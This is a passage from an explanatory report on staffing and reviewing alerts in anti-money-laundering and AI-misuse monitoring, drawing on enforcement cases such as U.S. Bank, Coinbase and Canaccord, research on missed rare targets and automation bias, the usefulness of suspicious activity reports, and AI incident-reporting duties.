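| FinCEN, 2020 | about 20 minutes per case | Evaluating an alert that has already become a case |
| FinCEN, 2024 | 1.98 hours per SAR | Evaluating cases and filing; omits the review of alerts |
| Bank Policy Institute, 2024 | 21.41 hours per SAR | All work on alerts, cases, drafting and quality checks |

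FinCEN's estimate leaves out the review of alerts because FinCEN lacked the data. The highest figure comes from Bank Policy Institute (2024), which asked 15 banks, each with at least $100 billion in assets, for the total hours of everyone who worked on alerts and investigations, and divided them by the number of SARs. The figure therefore includes time spent on false alerts. FinCEN replied that data from these banks probably could not be generalised to all firms. That objection is fair, and the institute wants lighter reporting rules, but an estimate that omits the review of alerts is a poor guide to how many reviewers a bank needs.

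Dividing 21.41 hours by 25 alerts gives about 51 minutes per alert. This average is rough because the two surveys cover different banks and years. It also includes long investigations, so the first review of a typical false alert must take much less time.

A second person usually rereads a sample of closed alerts to check whether the analyst looked at the right evidence and reached a sensible decision. This check relies on the analyst's notes. Under guidance published by the US credit union regulator (NCUA, 2025), firms need not document a decision not to file a SAR, and a short statement is usually enough if they do. This saves time on each alert, but a checker who finds no reasons in the file has to repeat the review to judge it.

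### What happens when there are too few reviewers

In the earlier example, the AI filter for deliberate misuse raised about 2,090 alerts a day, and the better version raised about 290. Suppose each review takes 15 minutes and an analyst has six productive hours a day. All of these numbers are assumptions.

| Alerts a day | Minutes per alert | Hours of review a day | Analysts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
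| 2,090 | 15 | 522 | 87 |
| 2,090 | 10 | 348 | 58 |
| 290 | 15 | 73 | 12 |

A firm that needs 87 analysts but has only 80 can review 1,920 alerts a day, so its backlog grows by 170 a day and reaches 42,500 after 250 working days. If 4.3% of alerts are real, as in the earlier example, the backlog then contains about 1,830 real cases. To clear it within another year, the firm would have to hire 14 more analysts, seven to keep up with new alerts and seven to work through the backlog.

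The firm could also avoid the backlog without hiring anyone, because 80 analysts could keep up if they spent a little under 14 minutes on each alert. The size of the queue would not show that the reviews had become shorter, or whether they had become worse.

Real backlogs have grown faster than this. At Block, the company behind the payment service Cash App, the backlog rose from about 18,000 alerts in 2018 to over 169,000 by 2020, according to the *Consent Order* (2025) from New York's financial regulator, NYDFS. Block had not predicted how many alerts its new customers would generate, and its new monitoring tools generated still more. TD Bank also had tens of thousands of alerts waiting in 2018.

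Between February 2021 and September 2022, Block filed suspicious activity reports (SARs) an average of 129 days after an alert. Investigations began an average of 70 days after the alert. Block's procedures gave analysts 60 days to review an alert and recommend whether to file. In some cases more than a year passed, and the customers could keep using the service in the meantime.

The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts by the end of 2021. Its monthly transactions that November were 25 times their January 2020 level. According to NYDFS's *Consent Order* (2023), Coinbase hired over 1,000 contractors to "burn through" the alerts, and in April 2022 it told the regulator that the backlog was gone.

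By then Coinbase's own quality checks had found serious problems. The training did not suit such a large workforce, and Coinbase had not properly tracked who attended. It hired an audit firm to check three contractors that had together cleared about 73,000 alerts. More than half of the sampled alerts failed. One contractor failed on 96% of a sample of 186 alerts of one kind, and another failed on 73% of the sampled alerts of one kind. Coinbase decided to review about 52,000 alerts again.

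An analyst can reach the right answer for poor reasons or forget to record a step, so a failed check does not mean that the customer was guilty. But NYDFS also found examples of possible money laundering, suspected child abuse material and potential drug trafficking that Coinbase had at first missed because of the backlog. The contractors cleared all the unread alerts, but they may not have much reduced the number of criminals Coinbase missed.

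### U.S. Bank let its staffing decide the number of alerts

A bank can prevent a backlog from appearing by limiting how many alerts its software raises. U.S. Bank did this from at least 2009 until 2014. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), the bank ran 22 scenarios and capped the number of alerts from the six that raised the most. It had 25 to 30 investigators for most of this period, and only 30 in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion. An employee noted that the number of alerts the staff worked on was "based solely on staffing levels".

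In December 2009 the officer in charge of AML warned the chief compliance officer that the staff was "stretched dangerously thin", and projected 47% more alerts. The AML officer asked again for more people in April 2010. The bank also paid investigators less than its competitors did, so some of them left. The chief compliance officer responded by adjusting the amount of monitoring to match the available staff.

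The caps were one of several limits on alerts. Under a 90-day rule, an account that had triggered an alert could not trigger another for 90 days, however suspicious its later activity was and even if the first alert had led to a SAR. The rule avoided wasting time on repeated alerts about the same harmless habit, but it also blocked new alerts about customers who had just aroused suspicion. In a 2013 review of just three scenarios, the bank concluded that the rule had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts.

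The bank often did not review even the alerts that the software raised. It reviewed fewer than 100 of the more than 57,000 customers whose wire transfers triggered alerts in June 2013, though some of the 57,000 may have been duplicates.

Managers knew the caps were excluding suspicious activity because the bank had run below-threshold tests since 2007. In November 2011, its AML staff found that an average of 50% of the transactions in these tests had led to a SAR over the previous year. At the 19 large banks in the 2017 survey, about 4% of ordinary alerts led to one. The activity U.S. Bank discarded was therefore about 12 times as likely to warrant a SAR as a typical alert at the surveyed banks.

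Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but in April 2012 the bank stopped the tests instead. FinCEN concluded that the bank stopped because the tests revealed a problem it was failing to address. Two years earlier, the AML officer had pointed out in writing that a regulator could use such test results to argue for more reviews.

The bank's supervisor, the OCC, had warned it several times against setting its monitoring to match its staffing levels, but the bank did not tell the OCC about the caps. Employees volunteered little to regulators, largely on the compliance chief's instructions. In 2013 a new AML officer described the program as an attempt to deceive the OCC. The compliance chief also removed references to the caps from a presentation that staff had prepared for the chief executive.

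Independent validation of the software, which the OCC had recommended since 2008, should have been another safeguard. But the manager who ran the system wrote the validation and asked a colleague to sign it, assuring the colleague that signing was "not making any representation" about having validated anything. The manager explained that an outside review would have cost tens of thousands of dollars.

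The bank later examined six-month samples of the period, including 1.7 billion transactions in deposit accounts. This look-back raised over 24,000 new alerts and led to 2,121 late SARs covering more than $700 million. Of these SARs, 1,528 resulted from the suppressed alerts. About one look-back alert in 11 led to a SAR, a far lower rate than in the below-threshold tests, probably because those tests covered only the activity closest to the limits. The number of missed reports must be higher than 2,121, since the look-back left out most of the period.

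In February 2018 FinCEN fined the bank $185 million. The OCC fined it $75 million, and its parent agreed with prosecutors to forfeit $528 million. These amounts overlap because FinCEN counted part of the parent's payment toward its own fine. In 2020 FinCEN also fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations. Two subordinates had told him that the caps made the system inadequate.

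Forbidding banks to consider their workload would be unrealistic, since every threshold affects it. FFIEC allows for this in its manual by telling examiners to check that alert volumes are not "tailored solely to meet existing staffing levels". A bank can defend a high threshold if tests just below it find little suspicious activity. U.S. Bank's caps were so hard to defend because its tests had found a great deal.

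### Canaccord's reviewers made their own limits

Reviewers at the broker Canaccord Genuity who could not cope made up their own limits, unlike at U.S. Bank, where managers designed them. From 2018 to 2022, Canaccord was among the five largest traders of low-priced US shares outside the main exchanges, a market that attracts fraud. It relied on surveillance reports, which list trades that match a suspicious pattern. FinCEN found that until late 2021, four employees with other duties had to review more than 100 different reports, many of them daily.

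Some types of report went unread for months, and others for up to four years. A daily report on wash sales (trades in which someone in effect sells shares to themselves to make a stock look active) often ran to more than 50 pages. The employee responsible could not tell wash sales from legitimate trades, did not know what management wanted, and stopped reading the report.

The reviewers shortened other reports until they were manageable. A daily report on low-priced shares could contain 50,000 lines. Its reviewer kept only trades of more than 1 million shares that made up over half of that day's market volume, and admitted choosing this filter to limit the work. The report sometimes listed the market volume as "null" for shares that had traded that day, so the filter could easily have dropped those trades. A new employee set the limits for another report by trial and error during the first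 couple of weeks in the job, without guidance from a supervisor.

Canaccord also had a report for detecting pump-and-dump schemes, in which fraudsters talk up a share and then sell it to the people they have persuaded. At first the report showed only shares whose price had moved by 25% in a day. One of the shares involved, Blue Eagle Lithium, rose 65% during January 2019. A share can rise that much in a month by gaining about 2.4% each trading day, far below the 25% threshold. The head of trading compliance eventually recommended a SAR on Blue Eagle, based on the June report, but Canaccord never filed one.

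The firm had no formal AML training until November 2021, and one former employee called the job "trial-by-fire". It hired a head of trading compliance who had no AML experience and saw the reports for two days before the previous head left. The other reviewers also lacked experience, and their job advertisements had not mentioned AML.

In late 2020, FINRA asked Canaccord for evidence that its staff had reviewed certain reports. One employee falsified nearly 400 documents to provide it, and a second falsified more records and backdated some policies. Canaccord later dismissed both. Its annual independent tests had not detected the gaps. For several years, many of the reports had not led to a single escalation. Managers overlooked this simple warning sign, which should have been questioned in a market so prone to fraud.

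FinCEN's preliminary count is that Canaccord failed to file at least 160 suspicious activity reports, involving an estimated several thousand transactions. Its $80 million penalty in 2026 came 13 years after FINRA first criticised its monitoring. A consultant who examined the firm in November 2023 found that it still had no written procedures for these reviews and no quality checks on investigations.

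### Rare cases and machine advice

More staff and better training would have helped all these firms, but even careful reviewers make mistakes when nearly everything they see is innocent. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested this in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images that resembled airport baggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in 10 did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

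About 4% of AML alerts at large banks lead to a report, which puts them between the last two conditions. If reviewers of AI alerts missed 20% of the real cases, a filter that detects 90% of misuse would lead to action on only 72% of it. The true share missed could be larger or smaller, because an analyst reads a file for many minutes, while the volunteers glanced at a picture.

Researchers also disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that many of the misses were slips by people who had got used to pressing the "nothing here" key. When volunteers could correct their last answer, most of the effect disappeared. But Wolfe and colleagues, in a second paper the same year, found that the effect persisted across a series of experiments. They concluded that people see just as well when targets are rare but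 are more ready to answer that nothing is there.

The second paper also found that short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback kept people alert during the long stretches when targets were rare. A firm could copy this by regularly giving its reviewers a batch of known cases and telling them afterwards which ones they got wrong.

Reviewers also make errors by following wrong advice from a machine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did so about 82% and 45% of the time, respectively.

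Experience helped, but even the experts did much worse with bad advice. Banks often use recent graduates for first-level alert review, and these analysts may catch few of a language model's mistakes when it recommends closing an alert. A firm could hide the recommendation until the analyst has recorded a decision. This takes extra time on every alert, so the firm might do it only for a random sample and compare how often analysts agree with the model when they can and cannot see its recommendation.

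### Who would review AI alerts

There appear to be no published figures on how many people review AI-use alerts in banks, brokers, insurers or hospitals, how long each review takes, or how many alerts are waiting. Most of the supervisors, compliance staff and security teams likely to do this work have other duties, as Canaccord's four reviewers did. This is a reason to expect unread alerts when a firm adds AI monitoring without adding staff.

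Reviewers will need different skills for different alerts. Someone checking a prompt for leaked data has to know which information is confidential and what the employee's job involves. Someone reviewing a chatbot's investment advice has to know the suitability rules. Someone judging an AI agent's actions has to be able to read technical logs and find out what the agent had permission to do. Few people can do all of this well, so a firm should send each kind of alert to reviewers with the right skills for it. Otherwise some reviewers will be unable to judge the alerts they receive, like the Canaccord employee with the wash-sales report.

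The time each alert takes will vary as much as the skills it requires. Suppose that 1,500 of the 2,090 daily alerts are data-loss warnings that take two minutes each, 500 take 15 minutes each, and 90 involve agents and take two hours each. Reviewing them all would take 355 hours a day, or about 59 analysts, and the 90 agent alerts would account for about half of that time. A firm that planned its staffing around chatbot prompts could run short of analysts soon after it introduced agents, even if the total number of alerts barely changed.

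The number of AI alerts could also grow as suddenly as it did at Coinbase, because a firm can start hundreds of agents in an afternoon, whereas an employee can type only so many prompts a day. But a firm has more control over this growth than an exchange has over its customers' trading. The firm can delay a new tool until it has enough reviewers, or restrict the tool so that fewer of its actions need review.

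### Automated closure

A firm with too few reviewers could let a model close the alerts that look harmless. If the model closed 80% of the 2,090 daily alerts, about 418 would remain, and 17 or 18 analysts could review them instead of 87. But the best system in Torres and colleagues' test of laundering alerts failed to escalate a quarter of the real cases. At that rate, the model would wrongly close about 22 of the 90 real alerts that the filter raises each day, or more than 5,600 a year.

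The understaffed firm with 80 analysts had about 1,830 real cases in its backlog after a year. Automated closure at this error rate would wrongly close three times as many real cases and leave no backlog, whereas analysts could still find the 1,830 cases in the queue. This comparison slightly overstates the disadvantage of automation, since human reviewers also miss some of the cases they read and a better model would make fewer mistakes. But a good model and a bad one would both leave no backlog, so the firm couldn't use its size to tell them apart.

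Reviewing a random sample of the automatically closed alerts would distinguish them. If analysts reviewed 100 of these alerts each day without knowing how they had been closed, the work would take about 25 hours a day, or four people. After 20 working days they would have read 2,000 alerts and could expect to find about 27 real cases. The firm could then estimate that the model was wrongly closing between 14 and 31 real cases a day. With this review, the firm would need about 22 analysts in all, a quarter of the original 87.

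Automated closure can therefore remove much of the bottleneck if the firm keeps testing it and acts on the results. U.S. Bank's caps and its 90-day rule were also automated closure, in a much cruder form, and the bank tested its limits for years. A firm that finds real cases among its closed alerts will face the same choice between paying for more reviews and ending the tests.

Rules that mute repeated alerts need particular care. If an employee pastes the same harmless template into a prompt every day, it is reasonable to mute any alerts this sets off. But the same rule could also mute alerts about someone who copies a few client records a day. A safer rule would mute only alerts about the same text, and raise a new one when the amount or type of data changed.

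### Figures that would expose trouble

A manager who sees only the number of open alerts can't tell whether the review process works. Coinbase reported a cleared backlog, and U.S. Bank's caps kept its queue short. The following figures would say more:

| Figure | Warning sign | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time from alert to first review, and age of the oldest unread alert | Either one keeps rising | Block's cases waited 70 days on average |
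| Share of alerts that nobody read, including those that a cap, filter, mute rule or model removed | A large share, or one that no test supports | U.S. Bank read fewer than 100 of over 57,000 |
| Results of sampled re-review, for each team and type of alert | High failure rates that an overall average would hide | 96% and 73% for two of Coinbase's contractors |
| Escalations from each rule or report | None for months | Canaccord's reports over several years |
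| Typical minutes per alert | A sudden fall without a better tool or easier alerts | No published figure from these cases |
| Share of planted test cases that reviewers escalate | Well below the share they catch in training | No published figure from these cases |

The second figure is the easiest to get wrong. A firm that counts only the alerts that reach a reviewer will leave out everything an earlier filter removed. The count should start with the events that met the original rule, before any limit applied.

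These figures should also come from the system's own records wherever possible. Canaccord's employees could fake reviews because they produced the documents used as evidence. A log of when each reviewer opened an alert and which files they looked at is harder to fake. It can't prove that the reviewer thought about what was on the screen, so the firm still needs someone else to reread a sample of the alerts. This second reader should report to someone outside the review team, because at U.S. Bank the warning about the caps had to pass through the executive who wanted to keep them.

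## What happens to the reports

If the bank files a SAR on the furniture importer, the report joins millions of others in a FinCEN database. It will probably stay there until an investigator searches for the importer or the foreign company. Investigators use the database heavily, but most reports seem to contribute little to any case, and banks seldom find out which ones helped. No comparable system exists for reporting AI misuse. AI providers must report certain harms to various bodies, but they mostly decide for themselves whether to tell the police about a user.

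### Who searches the reports

US firms filed 4.8 million SARs in the year to September 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). They also filed 21.5 million CTRs, which are routine reports on large cash transactions. Britain received 866,616 SARs in the year to March 2025, 0.6% fewer than the year before, according to the IPA's newsletter for insolvency practitioners, *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026). Banks filed about 85% of the British reports, based on the sector figures in the National Crime Agency's *Suspicious Activity Reports Annual Report*. The United States had roughly 14 SARs per 1,000 people, and Britain had 12 or 13.

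FinCEN is far too small to investigate each report. According to Brookings' *What the FinCEN leaks reveal about the ongoing war on dirty money*, banks alone filed 4,000 SARs a year for each FinCEN employee. An employee who spent 1,500 hours a year only on these reports would have about 22 minutes for each.

Other agencies therefore do most of the searching. In fiscal 2025, 464 law enforcement, regulatory and national security agencies had access to FinCEN's search tool and ran 2.5 million searches. Some federal agencies also hold the data in their own systems, where they ran another 61 million. Software probably runs many of these, for example to check long lists of names.

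FinCEN also analyses reports in bulk. According to Morrison Foerster, in September 2026 FinCEN used 33,904 reports filed over a little more than two years to link about $12.7 billion of suspicious activity to online investment scams. A report can be useful in this kind of analysis even if it never leads to an arrest.

### Many cases have a report, but few reports help a case

Supporters and critics of the system quote very different figures for how useful the reports are, mostly because the figures are shares of different totals.

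| Source | Finding | Share of |
|---|---|---|
| US tax agency's criminal investigators, fiscal 2025 | 88.6% had a SAR, CTR or similar report on the main suspect | Cases opened |
| The same | 11.7% began with such a report | Cases opened |
| Europol survey, 2017 | About 10% had immediate investigative value | Reports received in the EU |
| Former senior police officials, 2019 | 1% to 2% were of immediate use | Reports |

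The first two figures come from FinCEN. The other two come from Redhead, who calls such estimates largely anecdotal because few agencies track what happens to a report. The Europol survey found that authorities kept most of the remaining reports for possible later use.

High and low figures can both be right. Suppose the police investigate 1,000 suspects and the database holds 100,000 reports. If 900 of the suspects appear in two reports each, 90% of the suspects have a report, but only 1.8% of the reports concern a suspect.

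The FBI's figures fit this pattern. Reports are linked to 38.8% of its active investigations into complex financial crime and 47.6% of those in its organised drug crime program. But the SARs that named FBI suspects in the five programs FinCEN lists total about 20,000, or one in 240 of all SARs filed that year. Other agencies investigate other people, so the share of SARs relevant to at least one agency's investigations is higher.

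A report on file may not have helped the investigation. Two thirds of the tax investigators' new cases had a CTR on the main suspect, which any business that takes a lot of cash will generate. The 11.7% is better evidence that reports help, because those cases started with a report, which was a SAR nine times out of ten. FinCEN also gives a 98% conviction rate for cases with reports, but no rate for similar cases without them.

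Investigators say the reports are valuable. For *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed six federal law enforcement agencies and found that more than 72% of their staff had used the reports in investigations. In FinCEN's 2025 survey, 91% of about 1,400 respondents called the data valuable. That survey is weaker evidence because its response rate was low, as FinCEN warns, and people who find a database useful are probably more likely to answer questions about it. Only 2% to 10% of users answered the surveys from 2018 to 2022, according to GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024).

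FinCEN's search tool records which CTRs investigators open, which gives a direct measure of use. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement had opened about 5.4% of the CTRs filed from 2014 to 2023. The share for SARs may well be higher, because a bank files a SAR only when something looks wrong.

### Why banks get so little feedback

Banks have asked for years which of their reports were useful. Treasury and some law enforcement agencies had measures such as the number of reports that led to investigations, but did not regularly share them, according to GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act*. Congress wanted the 2020 reform of the law to bring "more routine and systemic coordination, communication, and feedback", as FinCEN notes in its 2026 proposal.

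FinCEN has limited information to pass on about how agencies use the reports. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that most agencies did not record how they used the reports or whether the reports affected a case. Congress had required the Department of Justice to supply yearly statistics, including how often reports contributed to arrests and convictions. None of the agencies the department asked could provide them, partly because their data systems did not connect searches to case outcomes. The department's second annual report contained more statistics, but about 96% of searches now take place inside agencies' own systems, and FinCEN doesn't track how agencies use the data there.

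Secrecy and delay would limit feedback to banks even with better records. Investigators do not want a bank to know too much about an open case. A case can also take years, and by then the bank may have replaced the scenario that raised the alert.

Suppose a bank files 1,000 SARs a year on structuring and 1,000 on money that passes rapidly through accounts. Investigators use five of the first group and 100 of the second. If the bank knew this, it could move analysts from structuring to rapid movement. Otherwise, it gives both kinds of report equal weight and trains its next model to reproduce both. If it drops an unproductive scenario and a regulator objects, it also has no evidence to support its decision.

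Investigators do send banks one useful signal. Through FinCEN, they can ask thousands of financial institutions to check for accounts held by people reasonably suspected of money laundering or terrorism. In fiscal 2025 they made 1,065 requests about 6,883 subjects and received 64,259 positive responses. A bank that finds a match with a customer it never reported learns that it may have missed suspicious activity, although the customer is still only a suspect.

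### Takáts's model of crying wolf

A bank risks a penalty for failing to file a required SAR, but not for filing an unnecessary one. The economist Előd Takáts (2006) models how this affects the reports in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*. The model has one bank, one government and one money transfer, which is laundering with probability *α*.

1. The bank pays to monitor the transfer and gets a high or low signal. The signal is right with probability *δ*, which is more than one half.
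2. The bank decides whether to report the transfer.
3. The government sees only whether there is a report, and decides how hard to investigate.
4. If the government uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, the bank pays a fine *F*.

The probability that the transfer is laundering is *β₁* after a high signal and *β₀* after a low one:

**β₁ = αδ / (αδ + (1 − α)(1 − δ))**

**β₀ = α(1 − δ) / (α(1 − δ) + (1 − α)δ)**

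The bank files a report when the fine it expects for staying silent, *βpF*, is greater than the cost of the report, *c*. Here *F* is the fine and *p* is the chance that unreported laundering comes to light.

Suppose 1% of 100,000 transfers are laundering, the signal is right 90% of the time, a report costs $500, and unreported laundering comes to light 5% of the time. Then *β₁* is 8.3% and *β₀* is 0.11%. These numbers are invented, and the example simplifies the model by holding *p* fixed, whereas Takáts lets the government choose how hard to investigate. The last column assumes the government can investigate 1,000 transfers, picked at random from the reports, or from all transfers if there are no reports.

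| Fine for each missed case | What the bank reports | Reports | Laundering found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $120,000 | Nothing | 0 | about 10 |
| $120,000 to $8.9 million | Transfers with a high signal | 10,800 | about 83 |
| Above $8.9 million | Everything | 100,000 | about 10 |

A moderate fine leads the bank to share what it knows with the government, but an excessive fine makes it report transfers that it believes are almost certainly innocent, and investigators are then no better off than if they had no reports.

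Takáts proposes lower fines and a fee for each report. In the example, a $500 fee would double the cost of a report and therefore both limits. With the fee, a bank facing a $10 million fine would report only the suspicious transfers instead of everything. He also concludes that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will then investigate more. Unreported cases will be more likely to be discovered, so the same fine will put more pressure on the bank to report.

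The result depends on several assumptions. One is that a report cannot convey how suspicious the bank is, but a real SAR includes a written account, so investigators could in principle sort the strong reports from the weak. The result also depends on how investigators search. If they picked reports at random, weak ones would waste their time, but a million reports about other people hardly affect an investigator who searches for a suspect by name. The model therefore applies best to finding new suspects, and much less to searches for known ones.

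The model also assumes that regulators punish a bank only for the laundering it misses. Takáts acknowledges that they formally punish weak procedures too, but argues that in practice they judge the procedures by what the bank missed. Another assumption, only partly true, is that nobody can later check what the bank knew at the time. U.S. Bank's own test results showed what its managers knew, and a regulator with such records can punish a bank that ignored evidence without punishing every honest mistake.

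### Tests of defensive filing

In the United States, Takáts found the pattern the model predicts. Fines and suspicious activity reports rose over the decade before 2006, while money laundering prosecutions fell and estimates of the amount laundered stayed level. But prosecutors may have changed priorities for other reasons, and trends in one country aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

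Brigitte Unger and Frans van Waarden compared the Netherlands with the United States. Dutch banks filed fewer reports while US banks filed more, yet Dutch convictions for laundering rose. Brookings describes the comparison as showing relatively flat US convictions, while *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?* (Jensen, Hansen and Rose, 2025) describes it as showing a fall. Unger and van Waarden connect the difference between the countries with legal tradition, since Dutch regulators cooperate more with banks and US regulators are more confrontational.

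Jensen and colleagues studied reports from 2006 to 2014 and convictions up to 2016 in 28 EU countries. They compared each year's reports with average convictions over the next three years, both relative to population. Countries with more reports had more convictions, but not proportionally more. If convictions rose with the square root of reports, for example, four times as many reports would bring only twice as many convictions.

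The study then compared each country with itself over time, which removes lasting differences such as the legal definition of a report. The relationship remained, but it was no longer statistically significant once the study also allowed for a trend common to all countries. Reports per person had more than doubled in the typical country over those years, so anything else that rose in the same period would have seemed connected. The study does not support the idea that a country can raise convictions just by getting banks to file more reports. It also does not prove that extra reports are useless, because some cases take longer than three years and a report can also help convict someone of fraud or drug dealing.

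Evidence from Italy is mixed. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Pellegrina and colleagues that found Italian bankers were likely to cry wolf. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) uses detailed data from the Bank of Italy and the Italian FIU on inspections and the quality of reports to compare banks before and after an inspection with banks that had none. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authority took action afterwards, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is the best evidence against a simple version of the crying-wolf argument, since it suggests that some banks had been reporting too little.

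Lax policies may also lead to more reports. Gao et al. (2022) found more SARs in US counties whose banks faced strong competition, low profits or a shortage of capital, and argue that such banks adopt laxer policies, which attract criminals. A bank's SAR count therefore can't show whether the bank is reporting out of fear, monitoring carefully or attracting launderers.

Taken together, these studies make defensive filing a real risk, but none of them measures what share of reports is defensive.

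### Does the system work?

Ronald Pol called AML "the world's least effective policy experiment" in a 2020 paper. Pol argues that authorities seize less than 0.1% of criminal proceeds, that the system costs far more than it recovers, and that governments should measure reductions in crime instead of counting the reports filed. The costs are certainly large. Redhead cites estimates by LexisNexis, which sells compliance services, that financial firms in the main markets spend about $181 billion a year on fighting financial crime. Monitoring and reporting probably account for more than $54 billion of that.

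Monitoring could still deter crime by making laundering harder, even if authorities seized nothing. Takáts cites estimates that launderers charge 5% to 15% of the money they handle. A criminal with $1 million to launder would lose $50,000 to $150,000 in fees, compared with an average of $1,000 if authorities seize 0.1%. But launderers would charge something even if banks reported nothing, and nobody knows how much of the fee is due to AML rules.

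The reports also help investigators in ways that a seizure rate doesn't measure. The tax investigators opened more than one in ten of their cases because of a bank's report, and some of those cases might not otherwise have existed. In Britain, according to IPA, the authorities denied suspected criminals a record £382.6 million in the year to March 2025, which is a real benefit but small compared with what banks spend.

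Michael Levi and Peter Reuter are more cautious than Pol. In 2006 they wrote that the system's success in suppressing crime was "entirely a matter of speculation", and in a 2018 paper with Terence Halliday they still found too little reliable data to evaluate the system properly. GAO reached a similar conclusion about the United States in 2024, because no agency had complete data on the results of investigations.

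Pol is probably right that the system takes very little money from criminals directly, but that does not show that laundering would stay the same if banks stopped reporting. Governments could learn more about the effect of reporting by varying the rules. In September 2026, for example, FinCEN narrowed a special order on small cash transactions near the Mexican border from whole counties in Texas and New Mexico to particular zip codes. Researchers could compare investigations inside and outside those zip codes if the agencies recorded which reports they used.

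### Who must report AI misuse

A bank has no general duty in the United States or the European Union to report that somebody misused AI. Particular events do trigger a report:

| Event | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incident with a high-risk AI system in the EU | Provider | National market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most serious cases, such as disruption of critical infrastructure |
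| Serious incident with one of the most capable general-purpose models in the EU | Provider | The EU's AI Office | Without undue delay |
| Critical safety incident with a frontier model in California | Developer | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Apparent child sexual abuse material in the US | Online service, including AI providers | National Center for Missing and Exploited Children | As soon as reasonably possible |
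| Suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more in the US, with or without AI | Bank | FinCEN | Generally 30 days |

The first duty, in Article 73 of the EU AI Act, covers only high-risk systems. It was due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus has postponed the duties for those systems. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the new dates are August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval and December 2, 2027 for the rest. Reports under Article 73 are therefore unlikely to arrive in any number before the end of 2027. The duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and California's since January 2026.

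The AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences: death or serious injury to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. Systems that score people's credit or price their life and health insurance count as high-risk. If such a system unlawfully rejected applicants because of their ethnic origin, its provider might have to report it. If an employee used a general assistant to extract client data and then sold the data, this duty would not normally apply, though the bank might have to report a data breach.

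A SAR concerns a person the bank suspects, whereas an AI incident report mainly concerns a system that has caused harm. An incident report is closer to a report on a faulty medical device, in that it can help a regulator find a dangerous product but will rarely help the police find a fraudster.

Banks already report some AI misuse through SARs. In November 2024 FinCEN issued an alert on fraud that uses deepfakes, such as false identity documents made with AI, and asked banks to include a specific phrase in any related SAR. Investigators can then find these reports with one search.

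### When an AI provider tells the police

Outside these duties, providers set their own rules. OpenAI explained its procedure in August 2025. When its systems detect a user who seems to be planning to hurt others, they send the conversation to a small team of trained reviewers, who can ban the account. If the reviewers find "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", OpenAI may refer the case to the police. At the time, it did not refer self-harm cases, to protect users' privacy.

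The best-documented test of such a rule came in Canada. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a user whose conversations its systems had flagged for violent content. According to The Wall Street Journal, about a dozen employees discussed the case and some wanted to alert the police. The company did not refer the conversations because it decided they did not show a credible and imminent threat. In February 2026 the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and OpenAI then contacted the police.

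Later that month OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had loosened its criteria for referring accounts. A user no longer had to mention a target, a method and a time, and the company would have referred the June account under the new criteria. OpenAI had also found a second account, which the attacker had opened after the ban.

The ban therefore removed one account without stopping the user, and it gave the police no information. Canadian police had visited the home several times over concerns about mental health, and had once taken away firearms that they later returned. If OpenAI had referred the case, the police might have judged it more serious than OpenAI's reviewers did because they had those records, though nobody can know whether they would have acted.

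One terrible case is not enough to set a threshold. OpenAI has not published how many other users it banned for similar conversations, or how many of them went on to hurt anyone. If it banned 5,000 such users a year and five of them were planning an attack, referring all 5,000 would send the police to 4,995 people who were not planning one. These numbers are invented, but the police would need the real ones to judge whether a looser rule is worth the extra visits.

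Providers also report organised crime and espionage to the authorities. In November 2025 Anthropic described how it had found a group, which it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state, using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including financial institutions. Over ten days the company mapped the operation, banned accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. A report of such an attack offers much more to check than a report of a violent conversation, because it can include technical evidence, such as internet addresses and attack methods, that victims can compare with their own logs.

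Reports of child abuse material come closest to a SAR system for AI, because US law requires them and a central body receives them. WIRED reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had sent 75,027 reports in the first half of that year, compared with 947 in the first half of 2024. The company attributed the increase partly to more users, image uploads and more reviewing capacity, so the figures don't measure growth in the crime.

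The volume of reports has already caused trouble. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the national center received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, the great majority from Amazon, which had found the material in data collected for training AI. Amazon did not say where the data had come from, which investigators needed to know, so the center could not act on those reports. This problem is different from crying wolf, because each report may have concerned a real crime.

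### Proposals to copy AML duties

**Customer checks by computing providers.** Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in 2023 that companies renting out large amounts of computing power should identify their biggest customers, much as banks do, and report the riskiest uses to the government. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a related rule that would have made cloud companies verify foreign customers and report those training large models that could assist cyberattacks. In January 2025 President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the rule.

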